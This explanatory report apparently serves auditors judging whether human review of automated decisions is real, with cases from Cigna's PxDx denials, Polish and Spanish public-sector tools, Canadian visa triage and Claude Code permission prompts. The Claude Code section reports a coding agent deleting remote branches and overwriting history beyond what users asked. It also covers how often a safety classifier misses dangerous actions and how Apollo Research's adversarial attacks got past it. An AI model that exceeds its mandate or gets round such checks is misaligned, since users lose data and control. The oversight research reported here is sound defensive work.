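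Muney told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx cases. But in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, Cigna said that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It said these reviews could be efficient because the policies already reflected the medical evidence.

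A short review could be a real one if Cigna's description is right and the rule requires only a comparison of the codes. But if the rule requires a doctor to judge the individual patient's need, even a careful comparison would not satisfy it. An auditor therefore has to determine what "review" means before choosing a minimum time.

The codes can leave out information that justifies a test, as one patient's appeal shows. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna denied the claim as not medically necessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records contained no earlier diagnosis of the deficiency. An independent doctor then read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

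A single case can't show how often PxDx was wrong, and appeals in general are a poor guide. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, and those who do may have stronger cases than the rest. Estimating the error rate would require auditing a sample of all the denials, including those nobody appealed.

### The ruling and what it left open

The 2024 complaint names six patients as plaintiffs in a case that began in California in July 2023. Its figures of 300,000 denials and 1.2 seconds come from ProPublica, so the complaint isn't independent evidence for either number.

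In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's motion in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a US judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law.

Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. He let some of the patients continue with two other claims. One alleges that Cigna breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, and the other alleges unfair competition under California law.

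Cigna had argued that it kept its promise because doctors used PxDx to make the decisions. Drozd rejected this, holding that the plan's plain language doesn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was ruling on what the promise means and did not find that Cigna's doctors only pushed a button, which remains an allegation. He also treated the review time as an allegation, writing that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

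Judge Drozd did consider evidence on one question, whether PxDx had handled the patients' claims. Cigna's medical officer Julie Kessel stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the provider, and that no such letters existed for three of the six patients. The patients argued that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but offered no evidence. Drozd found no genuine dispute that the three patients' claims were handled without PxDx, so those three could not sue over its use.

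An auditor may want to draw the same inference from a missing document. That inference is sound only if the system reliably produces the document. The auditor can test this by checking whether a sample of known PxDx denials have their letters.

In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. It denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and the allegation about 1.2 seconds. In the joint report that month, it called the figure inaccurate and said the evidence would show this, but gave no figure of its own.

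In August 2026 the case was still more than a year from trial, which an earlier order had set for 30 November 2027. According to Dababneh, Rentsch and Cigna's *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Lawyers had questioned several Cigna witnesses and planned to question the company's remaining representative in October. The parties asked the judge to set a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to request class certification, which would let them represent other patients, and to make the last reply due in March 2027. At the time of the filing, no court had determined how long Cigna's doctors spent on a claim or what they looked at.

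### Setting a minimum plausible review time

An auditor with access to individual review times needs a standard to compare them with. One such standard is the minimum plausible review time, the shortest time in which a competent reviewer could do what the review rule requires. Reviews shorter than this need an explanation.

Adults read English non-fiction silently at roughly 240 words a minute, or four words a second, so a 1,200-word case file takes about five minutes to read. In 9.6 seconds, an adult could read about 38 words, and in 1.2 seconds, about five.

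Experienced reviewers rarely read every word, so the auditor should count only the parts needed to decide the case. By Cigna's account, these might be the two codes and a few other details for a PxDx claim, perhaps 20 words in all. A doctor who already knows the coverage policy would need at least five seconds to review them. If the rule requires an individual medical judgement, the auditor should also count the relevant part of the patient's record, which raises the minimum to minutes.

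Timed expert reviews are better evidence, because they include the time to think. The auditor could run them as follows.

1. Choose a sample of past cases of each main type, including easy ones.
2. Ask several experienced reviewers from outside the team under audit to decide each case and write down the reason.
3. Discard the reviews that reached a wrong answer or missed a required step.
4. For each type of case, set the minimum near the fast end of the remaining times, for example at the time that only 5% of them beat.

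The fast end of the review times is the right choice for step 4, not the average, because about half of all careful reviews may be faster than the average. Another reason is that people tend to work more slowly when they know someone is timing them.

With a 5% cut-off, the auditor should expect some proper reviews to fall below the minimum. Suppose that 400 of a team's 1,000 reviews do. If *r* is the share of reviews that were not real, and all of those were fast, then:

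r + 0.05 × (1 − r) = 0.40

This gives *r* = 0.37, so about 370 of the reviews don't seem genuine. The estimate assumes that the team's careful reviewers work at the same speed as the experts. It doesn't identify which of the 400 were genuine, so the auditor shouldn't accuse anyone based on a single fast review.

### Methods from educational testing

Researchers who study testing have a similar problem. In a computer test that doesn't count towards a grade, some people answer questions before they could have read them. Researchers call this rapid guessing and detect it from response times.

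The simplest method is to set a time threshold for each question and count any faster answer as a rapid guess. Researchers can choose the threshold in several ways.

- **A fixed time:** for example, three seconds for every question. This is easy to apply but ignores differences in length.
- **A share of the average:** often 10% of the average time people took on the question, with a maximum of 10 seconds.
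- **The shape of the data:** a chart of response times may have one peak at two or three seconds and another at 40. The threshold goes in the gap.
- **Accuracy:** on a question with four options, guesses are right about 25% of the time. The threshold goes where accuracy begins to rise above that level.

Setting the threshold as a share of the average review time would fail badly in a case like Cigna's. If the average were 1.2 seconds, a 10% threshold would be 0.12 seconds, and hardly any review would fall below it. The method works only if most reviewers are making an effort, which is what an auditor is trying to find out. A minimum set by outside experts doesn't have this weakness.

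The accuracy method needs cases with known answers, which an auditor can get from a sampling audit or from planted cases. If reviewers who take less than 20 seconds miss nearly every wrong proposal, and those who take longer catch many of them, 20 seconds is a reasonable threshold.

Researchers then calculate the share of questions on which a person spent at least the threshold time. An auditor can do the same for reviewers, so someone who met the minimum on 350 of 500 cases would score 0.70. Comparing reviewers with similar cases can show whether fast approvals come from one person or the whole team. Fast approvals across the team would suggest a problem with the workload or the screen design.

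A fixed threshold treats a review of 19 seconds as completely different from one of 21. Mixture models avoid this by giving each review a probability. The analyst assumes that the times come from two overlapping groups, rapid and considered, and software estimates the size, typical time and spread of each. If *p* is the share of rapid reviews, and *f* and *g* describe how common each time *t* is among rapid and considered reviews respectively, then:

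probability that a review was rapid = p·f(t) ÷ [p·f(t) + (1 − p)·g(t)]

Suppose the software estimates that 40% of a team's reviews are rapid, with a median of 4 seconds, and that the considered ones have a median of 60 seconds. Both groups have the long tail of slow cases that is typical of response times. (The figures below use lognormal curves with a spread of 0.6 on the log scale.)

| Review time | Probability that the review was rapid |
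|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 95% |
| 15 seconds | 46% |
| 20 seconds | 9% |

The auditor could put the 10-second reviews first in line for a closer look and leave the 20-second ones until later.

The model separates fast reviews from slow ones but doesn't show why they differ. The fast group may consist of easy cases, so the analyst should fit the model separately for each type of case. If everybody rushes, there may be no slow group, but the software will still produce two groups if set to do so. The analyst should also check whether a single group fits the data equally well.

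All of these methods need a review time for each case. When a reviewer approves 50 cases with one click, the log may hold only one time for the batch. Dividing that time by 50 gives only an average, which doesn't show how long the reviewer spent on any one case.

### Reasons a recorded time can be wrong

Even a separate time for every case can mislead, and the mistakes go in both directions.

| What happened | Recorded time | What the auditor can check |
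|---|---|---|
| The reviewer left the case open and went to lunch | Too long | Long gaps without scrolling or clicking |
| The reviewer had several cases open at once | Too long | Whether the recorded times add up to more than the hours worked |
| The case was easy | Short but accurate | Expert times for the same type of case |
| The reviewer read the file before opening the case on the review screen | Too short | When the reviewer opened the documents in other systems |
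| The reviewer examined 50 cases, then approved them together | Close to zero for most | Earlier views of each case |
| The reviewer approved 50 cases unread | Close to zero for most | Earlier views of each case |

The last two rows have the same approval times and differ only in the record of earlier views, which many systems don't keep. An organisation that allows bulk approval should therefore log when a reviewer opens each case as well as when the reviewer approves the batch.

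Idle windows distort averages most. If a reviewer spends five seconds on each of nine cases and leaves a tenth open for an hour, the average is about six minutes, but the median is five seconds. An auditor should ask for the median and the full spread of times, and be wary of a report that gives only an average.

Short review times on easy cases also need careful interpretation. A doctor who knows the policy might need only a minute or two to properly check fifty claims for the same test, all with diagnoses that plainly don't qualify. The auditor can test this explanation by fully reviewing a random sample of the batch. If the sample includes cases that needed more thought, the batch wasn't as uniform as the reviewer assumed.

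### Waiting out the clock

Review times are most informative before reviewers know that anyone is checking them. Once an organisation sets a minimum of, say, 60 seconds, a reviewer who doesn't want to read a case can open it, answer emails and approve it a minute later. Software that disables the "approve" button for the first minute has the same weakness, and it also delays reviewers who have read the case in less time.

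When reviewers wait out a minimum review time, many reviews tend to end just after the minimum and few just before it, starting the week the organisation announced the rule. If reviewers were really reading more, they would probably also ask more questions and reject more wrong proposals. When review times go up and nothing else changes, the auditor should suspect that reviewers are just waiting.

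Logs of scrolling and opened documents make it harder to pass off waiting as reading, but a reviewer can scroll without reading, and staff may reasonably object to such close monitoring. Keeping the exact threshold private also helps, as does using it to choose which reviews to check rather than to judge performance. Targets for speed, however, push reviewers to hurry. Cigna says that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims, but a monthly count of cases cleared could still have this effect.

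The workload limit still helps after the timer stops working, because waiting takes up working hours. A doctor with 60,000 claims a month who waited 30 seconds on each, one at a time, would need 500 hours. If the organisation set a 30-second minimum without reducing the caseload, the doctor could meet it only by keeping several claims open at once, and the recorded times would add up to more than the hours worked.

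## Approval rates and planted dangerous commands in Claude Code

An organisation that doesn't time its reviewers can usually still count how often they agree with the software. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which appear before the agent takes an action such as running a command. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic accepts that most permission prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it thinks the 97% rate means many users are approving by habit.

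Users' settings support that reading. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either run Claude Code with permission checks bypassed or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Many users evidently don't think the prompts are worth the interruption.

### Why an approval rate of 97% proves little

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals and 30 of them are bad. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the other 970, for an approval rate of 97%, but much worse reviewers can have the same rate.

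| Reviewer | Bad proposals rejected (of 30) | Good proposals rejected (of 970) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Catches half of the bad proposals | 15 | 15 | 97% |
| Rejects 30 proposals at random | about 1 | about 29 | 97% |

In general, if *b* is the share of proposals that are bad, *c* is the share of bad proposals that the reviewer rejects (the catch rate) and *f* is the share of good proposals that the reviewer rejects, then:

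rejection rate = b × c + (1 − b) × f

An approval log shows only the rejection rate, so an auditor can't calculate the catch rate from it without knowing how many proposals were bad.

The 39% figure for plans doesn't solve this. A user may reject a plan over taste, or because it made them realise they wanted something else, while a single command often carries out a plan the user has already accepted. Users could therefore read both with equal care and still reject far more plans than commands.

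Approval rates also depend on which proposals reach the reviewer. If a company exempts harmless test runs, the remaining prompts will include a larger share of doubtful commands, and the approval rate may fall even if nobody is reading more carefully. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the rate at 93%. The difference between that and the later 97% could reflect less attention, better proposals or a different mix of prompts.

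Comparisons between reviewers are more useful if the organisation assigns cases at random. If one reviewer then approves 99.9% of cases and another approves 92% from the same queue, differences between their cases are unlikely to explain the gap, and an auditor should look at both reviewers' work.

### Officials in Poland and Spain who rarely changed the result

Caseworkers could change the category the Polish jobseeker algorithm recommended, but they did so in fewer than 4% of cases. They had to give a reason only when they disagreed with the software, so agreeing was less work.

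Staff may have agreed with the algorithm for reasons other than trust. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, partly because of government policy and the way their offices worked. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) notes that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. In an official evaluation cited by GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44% of staff said the tool was useless in their everyday work.

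The override rate also missed some of the caseworkers' control over the result. They entered the jobseeker's answers to the questionnaire, and some used those answers to influence the result. The log would then show that a caseworker accepted the algorithm's category, even though they had in effect chosen it. GISWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted a profile to meet the jobseeker's expectations, while for many others the computer made the final decision. An auditor would need the interview notes to tell these cases apart.

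The 95% acceptance rate for VioGén, the Spanish police tool, is widely quoted but old. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) takes it from a 2014 publication by Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also attributes it to a 2014 study. Officials still gave a figure of about 95% a decade later, according to a New York Times investigation that The Star published as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024).

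Eticas says both that 95% of scores stay unaltered and that 95% of officers chose not to alter them, which are different claims. Every officer might change one score in 20, or a few officers might make all the changes while the rest never make any. The overall rate is the same in both cases, but only the second would suggest that most officers had stopped questioning the tool.

VioGén's scores have missed serious danger. The Star reports that a judicial review of 98 killings found the tool had rated 55 of the women as at negligible or low risk. About 8% of women rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those rated at low risk, later reported being harmed again. But a low score doesn't mean no risk, and the officer may have had no evidence for a higher one. To find out how many scores an attentive officer would have raised, an auditor would have to check what the police knew at the time.

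### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

A planted case avoids this difficulty because the auditor knows the right answer beforehand. Anthropic used planted cases to compare people with the classifier that checks actions in auto mode.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

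The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers rejected only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
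| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

An approximate 95% confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the catch rate. For a catch rate *p* measured on *n* cases, it is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The intervals are 11.5% to 15.7% for the testers and 87% to 91% for the classifier. They account for chance in which testers and commands were chosen, but not for differences between this study and ordinary work.

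The testers and the classifier judged the same commands, so the clearest way to compare them is by the 806 cases where they disagreed. If they had been equally good, each would have been right in about 403. The actual split was 800 to 6, which is far too lopsided to be due to chance.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change. Fatigue or habit is a plausible explanation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. If Anthropic didn't randomise when the command appeared, the late group may have included more people who click through prompts quickly. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the timing or how large each group was.

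### How far the result applies to ordinary work

Anthropic tested its own product and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were or how closely they matched what Anthropic built the classifier to block.

The testers also weren't working on their own code. Developers who could lose a real database might read prompts more carefully, or they might read them less carefully after months of harmless prompts. The testers were probably more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated, so the results could be biased in either direction.

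The experiment measured only dangerous commands, so software that blocked every action would have caught all of them. The classifier was more selective than that in Anthropic's earlier evaluation, where it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

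Anthropic also used data from real use, which is weaker evidence than the experiment. An AI model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. For example, each mode could have 10,000 sessions, with 24 seriously harmful ones that the system flags. If the system flags 380 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. Users also choose their mode, and may choose differently for risky work. Anthropic would need to publish the harm rate in a random sample of all sessions to settle the point.

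The experiment doesn't show why testers approved 910 dangerous commands. Some probably didn't read the prompt, while others may have read it without recognising the danger.

### Physicians who examined the case and still missed errors

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied people who had to examine every case. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal, and gave them an AI system's recommendation for each. The researchers call the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students.

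The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, they had edited its recommendations so that 90% were correct in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally none. They also paired each sound in the last block with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer first. The other half had to classify each sound before seeing it, and could then change their own answer. Researchers call this second procedure cognitive forcing, and it is meant to stop people from simply adopting the AI's answer.

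Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 reported that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly whether it had changed.

In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were correct whenever they overrode it. They accepted 42% of its recommendations, so about two in five errors got through. An auditor would be unlikely to associate such a low approval rate with poor oversight.

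More overriding wouldn't always have helped, either. In the first block, participants scored 81%, but they would have scored 90% by accepting every recommendation, so their overrides lowered their score overall.

Cognitive forcing didn't improve performance. In the last block, participants who had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation scored 52% after seeing it, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The first group's unassisted answers stayed about as accurate as before, so the drop came from people changing right answers to wrong ones. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy may have led participants to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

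The study covered one narrow task in a laboratory, and every participant went through the blocks in the same order. Real malfunctions are often less abrupt than those in the study. The study still shows that a reviewer can spend time on a case, form an independent view and approve an error. A reviewer who misses a planted case has therefore failed to catch the error, but may not have been rubber-stamping.

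### How airports test their screeners

Airport security has used planted cases for decades. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the software displays a message that the item was a test, and the screener checks the X-ray image again without it. If the screener clears the bag, the software displays a message that they missed a test item. Airports use the results to train screeners and to monitor how well they detect threats.

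Other organisations could do the same with loan applications or an agent's commands. Neely (2026) suggests in *A human in the loop is not a control* that executives who rely on human oversight should mix known errors into the cases under review and record the share that reviewers catch. Neely also suggests that they set limits beyond which the machine must defer.

### Running planted tests in live work

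A planted case needs an answer that nobody can reasonably dispute. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, first establishes the correct answer independently, then introduces a single known error. An insurer could take a claim it approved last year, have two doctors confirm the decision, and then change the one fact that justified it.

The planted error should also resemble mistakes the system really makes. In an example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on a remote server. A reviewer would have to notice that the command went further than the request, which is harder than spotting a command unrelated to the task. So a test made up only of glaring errors will overstate how well reviewers do.

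How many cases to plant depends on how precisely the organisation needs to know the catch rate. With a catch rate near 50%, 100 planted cases give a margin of about 10 percentage points either way, and 400 give about 5. A team that reviews 2,000 cases a week and plants one in every 100 would need five weeks to plant 100. Scores for individuals are much less certain. A reviewer who catches 8 out of 10 could have a true catch rate from about 49% to 94%, so ten cases are too few to rank staff.

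If an organisation plants too many errors, the test may overstate the share that reviewers normally catch. People searching images tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. If one real case in 1,000 contains an error and the organisation plants errors in one in 100, reviewers will encounter errors about 11 times as often as usual.

Reviewers should know that the organisation plants cases, but not which ones or when. Telling them is fairer than testing them in secret, and may make them more attentive. Planted cases should arrive through the usual queue with ordinary-looking reference numbers and dates. Staff will tell each other about cases they recognise, so the organisation should keep writing new ones. If reviewers catch reused cases much more often than new ones, they have probably learned to recognise the reused ones.

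Approving a planted case must not cause harm. A claims office, for example, should hold the decision before the software sends a payment or letter. It should keep a separate register of planted cases, check that every one has left the live system, and exclude them from its statistics. Otherwise a later auditor may count them as real decisions. If a planted case replaced a real one, the real case still needs review.

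The organisation should count false alarms as well as catches when it scores the test, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. It can measure false alarms by including cases it knows to be correct. Asking reviewers to identify the error also helps, because otherwise someone who rejects a case for an unrelated reason gets credit for a catch.

These two measurements make the ordinary approval rate more informative. If *r* is the rejection rate in real work, the earlier formula can be rearranged:

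b = (r − f) ÷ (c − f)

Suppose reviewers reject 3% of real proposals, catch 60% of planted errors and wrongly reject 1% of good proposals. The estimated share of bad proposals is (0.03 − 0.01) ÷ (0.60 − 0.01), or about 3.4%. In every 10,000 proposals, about 340 would be bad, and reviewers would approve about 136 of those. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

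*Known Good, Known Bad* compares results under neutral instructions with results after an explicit request to audit. An organisation could make the same comparison with its reviewers to help explain why they miss errors. If their catch rate rises from 15% to 80% when they know a batch contains errors, they have the skill to find them but don't normally look closely enough. If it stays low, they probably need better information or training.

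### Replacing habitual approval with an automated check

Anthropic's experiment also supports changing the review rule. An organisation could openly exempt some actions from human review and have software check them, instead of requiring approvals that people give out of habit.

In the experiment, the classifier alone let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If each command had also needed a tester's approval, 110 would have got through, only six fewer.

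An open exemption would also make the log easier to interpret, because nobody would mistake automated checks for human reviews. An auditor could then use a rule replay to test whether the software stayed within the exemption.

Medicine has similar proposals. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) says the scholar Price argues for testing medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, partly to reduce dependence on overextended staff. Once a product was on the market, experts would spot-check it or audit random samples.

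One objection is that nobody may be accountable when the automated check fails, whereas a named approver can at least be asked to explain a decision. But that approver may have had little power to prevent the failure. Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone* explains that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because the person absorbs the blame much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

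*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) warns that if people can't oversee algorithms as intended, requiring them to do so reduces scrutiny without fixing the underlying problem. The accountability objection is therefore strongest where a person could have done a proper review. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* calls for reviewers to have knowledge and time. Where they lack these or something else they need for a proper review, it makes more sense to hold the manager who approved the exemption responsible, provided that the manager monitors the check and can withdraw it.

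Another objection is that software and people may miss the same errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which concerns doctors working with AI, argues that a second reader improves safety only if it doesn't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. Anthropic's numbers suggest some overlap. Testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, or 15%, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, or 5%. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people too. (Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and a few repeated ones could account for much of this gap.)

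Real users may have an advantage over the testers because they know what they meant by their requests. When Anthropic examined the classifier's misses on real actions, it found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) didn't cover overwriting the project's history. An experiment in which people work on someone else's project is unlikely to measure how much it helps users to know their own intent.

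An automated check can also make the same mistake for every customer, and attackers can search for its weak points. The safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with artificial attacks and reported the successful ones to Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo shared and a set that Anthropic never saw. Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the classifier, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in normal use.

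Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. Its results support exempting routine actions that are easy to undo and keeping human review for the few that are hard to undo. Reviewers would then see fewer prompts, which might keep their catch rate closer to the 17% that testers achieved early in a session than to the 5% they achieved later. Even 17% would be far too low for changes that could destroy a customer's data, so the organisation should plant test cases among those reviews too.

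## Sample checks of automatically approved Canadian visa applications

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) openly exempts some decisions from human review and has officers re-check a random sample of them. Its software approves part of some visitor-visa applications without an officer looking at that part. IRCC began with online applications from China and India in 2018 and added all other countries in January 2022 (*AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, 2026).

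### How IRCC sorts the applications

A visitor-visa applicant must be both eligible and admissible. Applicants are eligible if they meet the requirements for the visa, which include leaving Canada when their stay ends. They are inadmissible if something bars them from the country, such as a criminal record or a security concern. The software can find an applicant eligible, but it cannot find an applicant ineligible or decide admissibility.

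Nalbandian, who interviewed Canadian immigration officials, describes the process in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2021).

1. **Officer rules.** Experienced officers wrote rules that pick out applications needing an officer from the start, for example because a child is travelling alone.
2. **Model rules.** A machine-learning program produced a second set of rules from past decisions. These sort the remaining applications into three tiers.
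3. **Eligibility.** The software approves everyone in Tier 1, the simplest cases. Officers decide eligibility for Tiers 2 and 3 and for the applications picked out in step 1.
4. **Admissibility and final decision.** An officer handles both for every application, and only an officer can refuse a visa.

A typical Tier 1 applicant has visited Canada before without trouble. The China rules came from more than 180,000 applications that the Beijing office decided between 2015 and 2017, according to *Developing guidance for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (McEvenue and Mann, 2021). McEvenue worked for IRCC and Mann for Canada's justice department. The program looked for combinations of facts that had almost always led to approval, and a senior officer approved the rules before IRCC used them. *Fair Process* (Tao, 2025), a law thesis that draws on released government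 records, reports that the China model had five rules for identifying Tier 1 and 159 for the other two tiers.

When McEvenue and Mann wrote their paper in 2019, the system had sorted over 160,000 applications and approved eligibility for more than 55,000 of them, or about a third.

IRCC automates more than this in some other programmes. According to its *Uses of technology across the department*, software makes the final decision to approve some applications for electronic travel authorisations and for emergency travel from Ukraine.

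### The names on an automatically approved file

The record of a Tier 1 visa names the officer who made the final decision, but that officer probably didn't assess eligibility. Officers can overturn the software's approval, as IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* points out. But Nalbandian found that the department told officers not to revisit the approval unless they came across relevant information while checking admissibility or the passport.

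Each eligibility approval the system issued also has a person's name attached, because IRCC wanted someone to be accountable for it. The decision-maker of record is a Director General, a senior manager who approved the officer rules before they went into the system but did not approve individual applications. An auditor who took the name as proof of a review would therefore be wrong about all 55,000 cases.

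An auditor who sees an officer's name in a visa application's record may assume the officer did a full review. To avoid this mistake, the auditor needs separate entries for eligibility and admissibility, each showing whether a person or the software decided. In the coding agents' logs, by contrast, it was often unclear why nobody had reviewed an action.

IRCC's internal records may be good enough for an auditor inside the department to run a rule replay. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers a similar system for work permits. In it, the department answered yes when asked whether the audit trail records every decision the system makes and exactly which version of the system made it. The department also said that it logs overrides and changes to the system.

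Applicants have much less information. Immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari told New Canadian Media, for *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, that the records applicants can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated sorting played a role.

### How the impact level decides whether a person is needed

Canada's federal departments must follow the Treasury Board Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even when software handles only part of a decision and an officer makes the final decision.

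Under the Directive, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that gives points for each answer. The total determines the system's impact level, from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact), and the level determines which safeguards the department must have. Software may make decisions without direct human involvement at levels 1 and 2, but a person must make the final decision at levels 3 and 4.

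IRCC's visitor-visa system is at level 2, so the Directive would allow software to approve a visa without an officer. IRCC's own procedure is stricter and requires an officer to check admissibility and make the final decision. An auditor should test against IRCC's procedure and count any approval without an officer's admissibility check as a skipped review.

Departments complete the questionnaire themselves, so the level depends on their own view of the impact. For the work-permit system, IRCC answered that the stakes of the decisions were very high, which added four points. It also answered that there would be "little to no impact" on people's rights, health and finances, which added only one point each. It reasoned that the tools can approve people but can't refuse them.

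*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found similar reasoning in the visitor-visa assessment and compared it with online posts by applicants. One was a pregnant woman who needed her parents' help before the birth, but they had been refused visas. Officers make all the refusals, so IRCC can fairly say that the software didn't cause this refusal. But sorting affects how long people wait and which officer gets their file, and a questionnaire that considers only approvals omits these effects.

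According to the Treasury Board Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, putting safeguards in place doesn't change the level, so a department can't lower its level by promising more checks.

### What advance publication proves

The Directive requires a department to release the results of the assessment before the system goes into use. If the department later finds 1,000 unreviewed cases and claims that it had always meant to exempt them, an auditor can check whether an assessment published before those decisions covers that type of case.

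IRCC published its visitor-visa assessment on 21 January 2022, according to *Q-1772* (2023), its written reply to a parliamentary question. Three days later, IRCC (2022) announced that it was extending the system to all visitor-visa applications from outside Canada. By then it had used the system on more than a million applications, so most of the early exemptions came before IRCC published the assessment. IRCC didn't break the Directive by starting in 2018, because the Directive didn't yet exist.

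Departments must also update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. If the change log shows a new type of automatic approval and the assessment hasn't changed, the auditor should look for policy drift.

A published assessment shows that the department disclosed an exemption, but not necessarily that someone with authority approved it. The level 2 requirements do not include approval for the system to operate. The Treasury Board Secretariat proposed requiring departments to approve the assessment as well as publish it in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). For the early visitor-visa system, the Director General's sign-off is better evidence of approval.

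Outsiders also can't tell from the assessment whether a particular application qualified for the exemption. IRCC keeps the sorting rules secret to prevent fraud, a reasonable concern because applicants who knew the five Tier 1 rules for China could tailor their answers to them. As a result, only IRCC, or someone it gives access to, can rerun the rules to check an application.

Systems at level 2 or above need a peer review too. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, reviewed the visitor-visa model in 2018 and praised its method. Nalbandian objects that the government was in effect assessing itself. Tao notes that IRCC didn't publish the review until January 2025. IRCC acknowledges in its catalogue entry, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), that the review doesn't cover everything in the Directive.

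### The daily 10% check

McEvenue and Mann report that officers reviewed a random 10% of the cases the system had processed each day and reached the same decision 99.5% of the time. Nalbandian adds that the sample came from Tier 1 and that the officers didn't know the system had already approved these applicants. IRCC's target was 99% agreement, which the system met from its launch until 19 February 2020.

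McEvenue and Mann don't give the number of disagreements, but if IRCC sampled 10% of the 55,000 automatic approvals, officers re-checked about 5,500 and disagreed with about 28. The disagreement rate among all automatic approvals was probably between 0.3% and 0.7%, by the confidence interval formula used for the Claude Code experiment. At 0.5%, officers would have disagreed with about 250 of the 49,500 approvals they didn't re-check.

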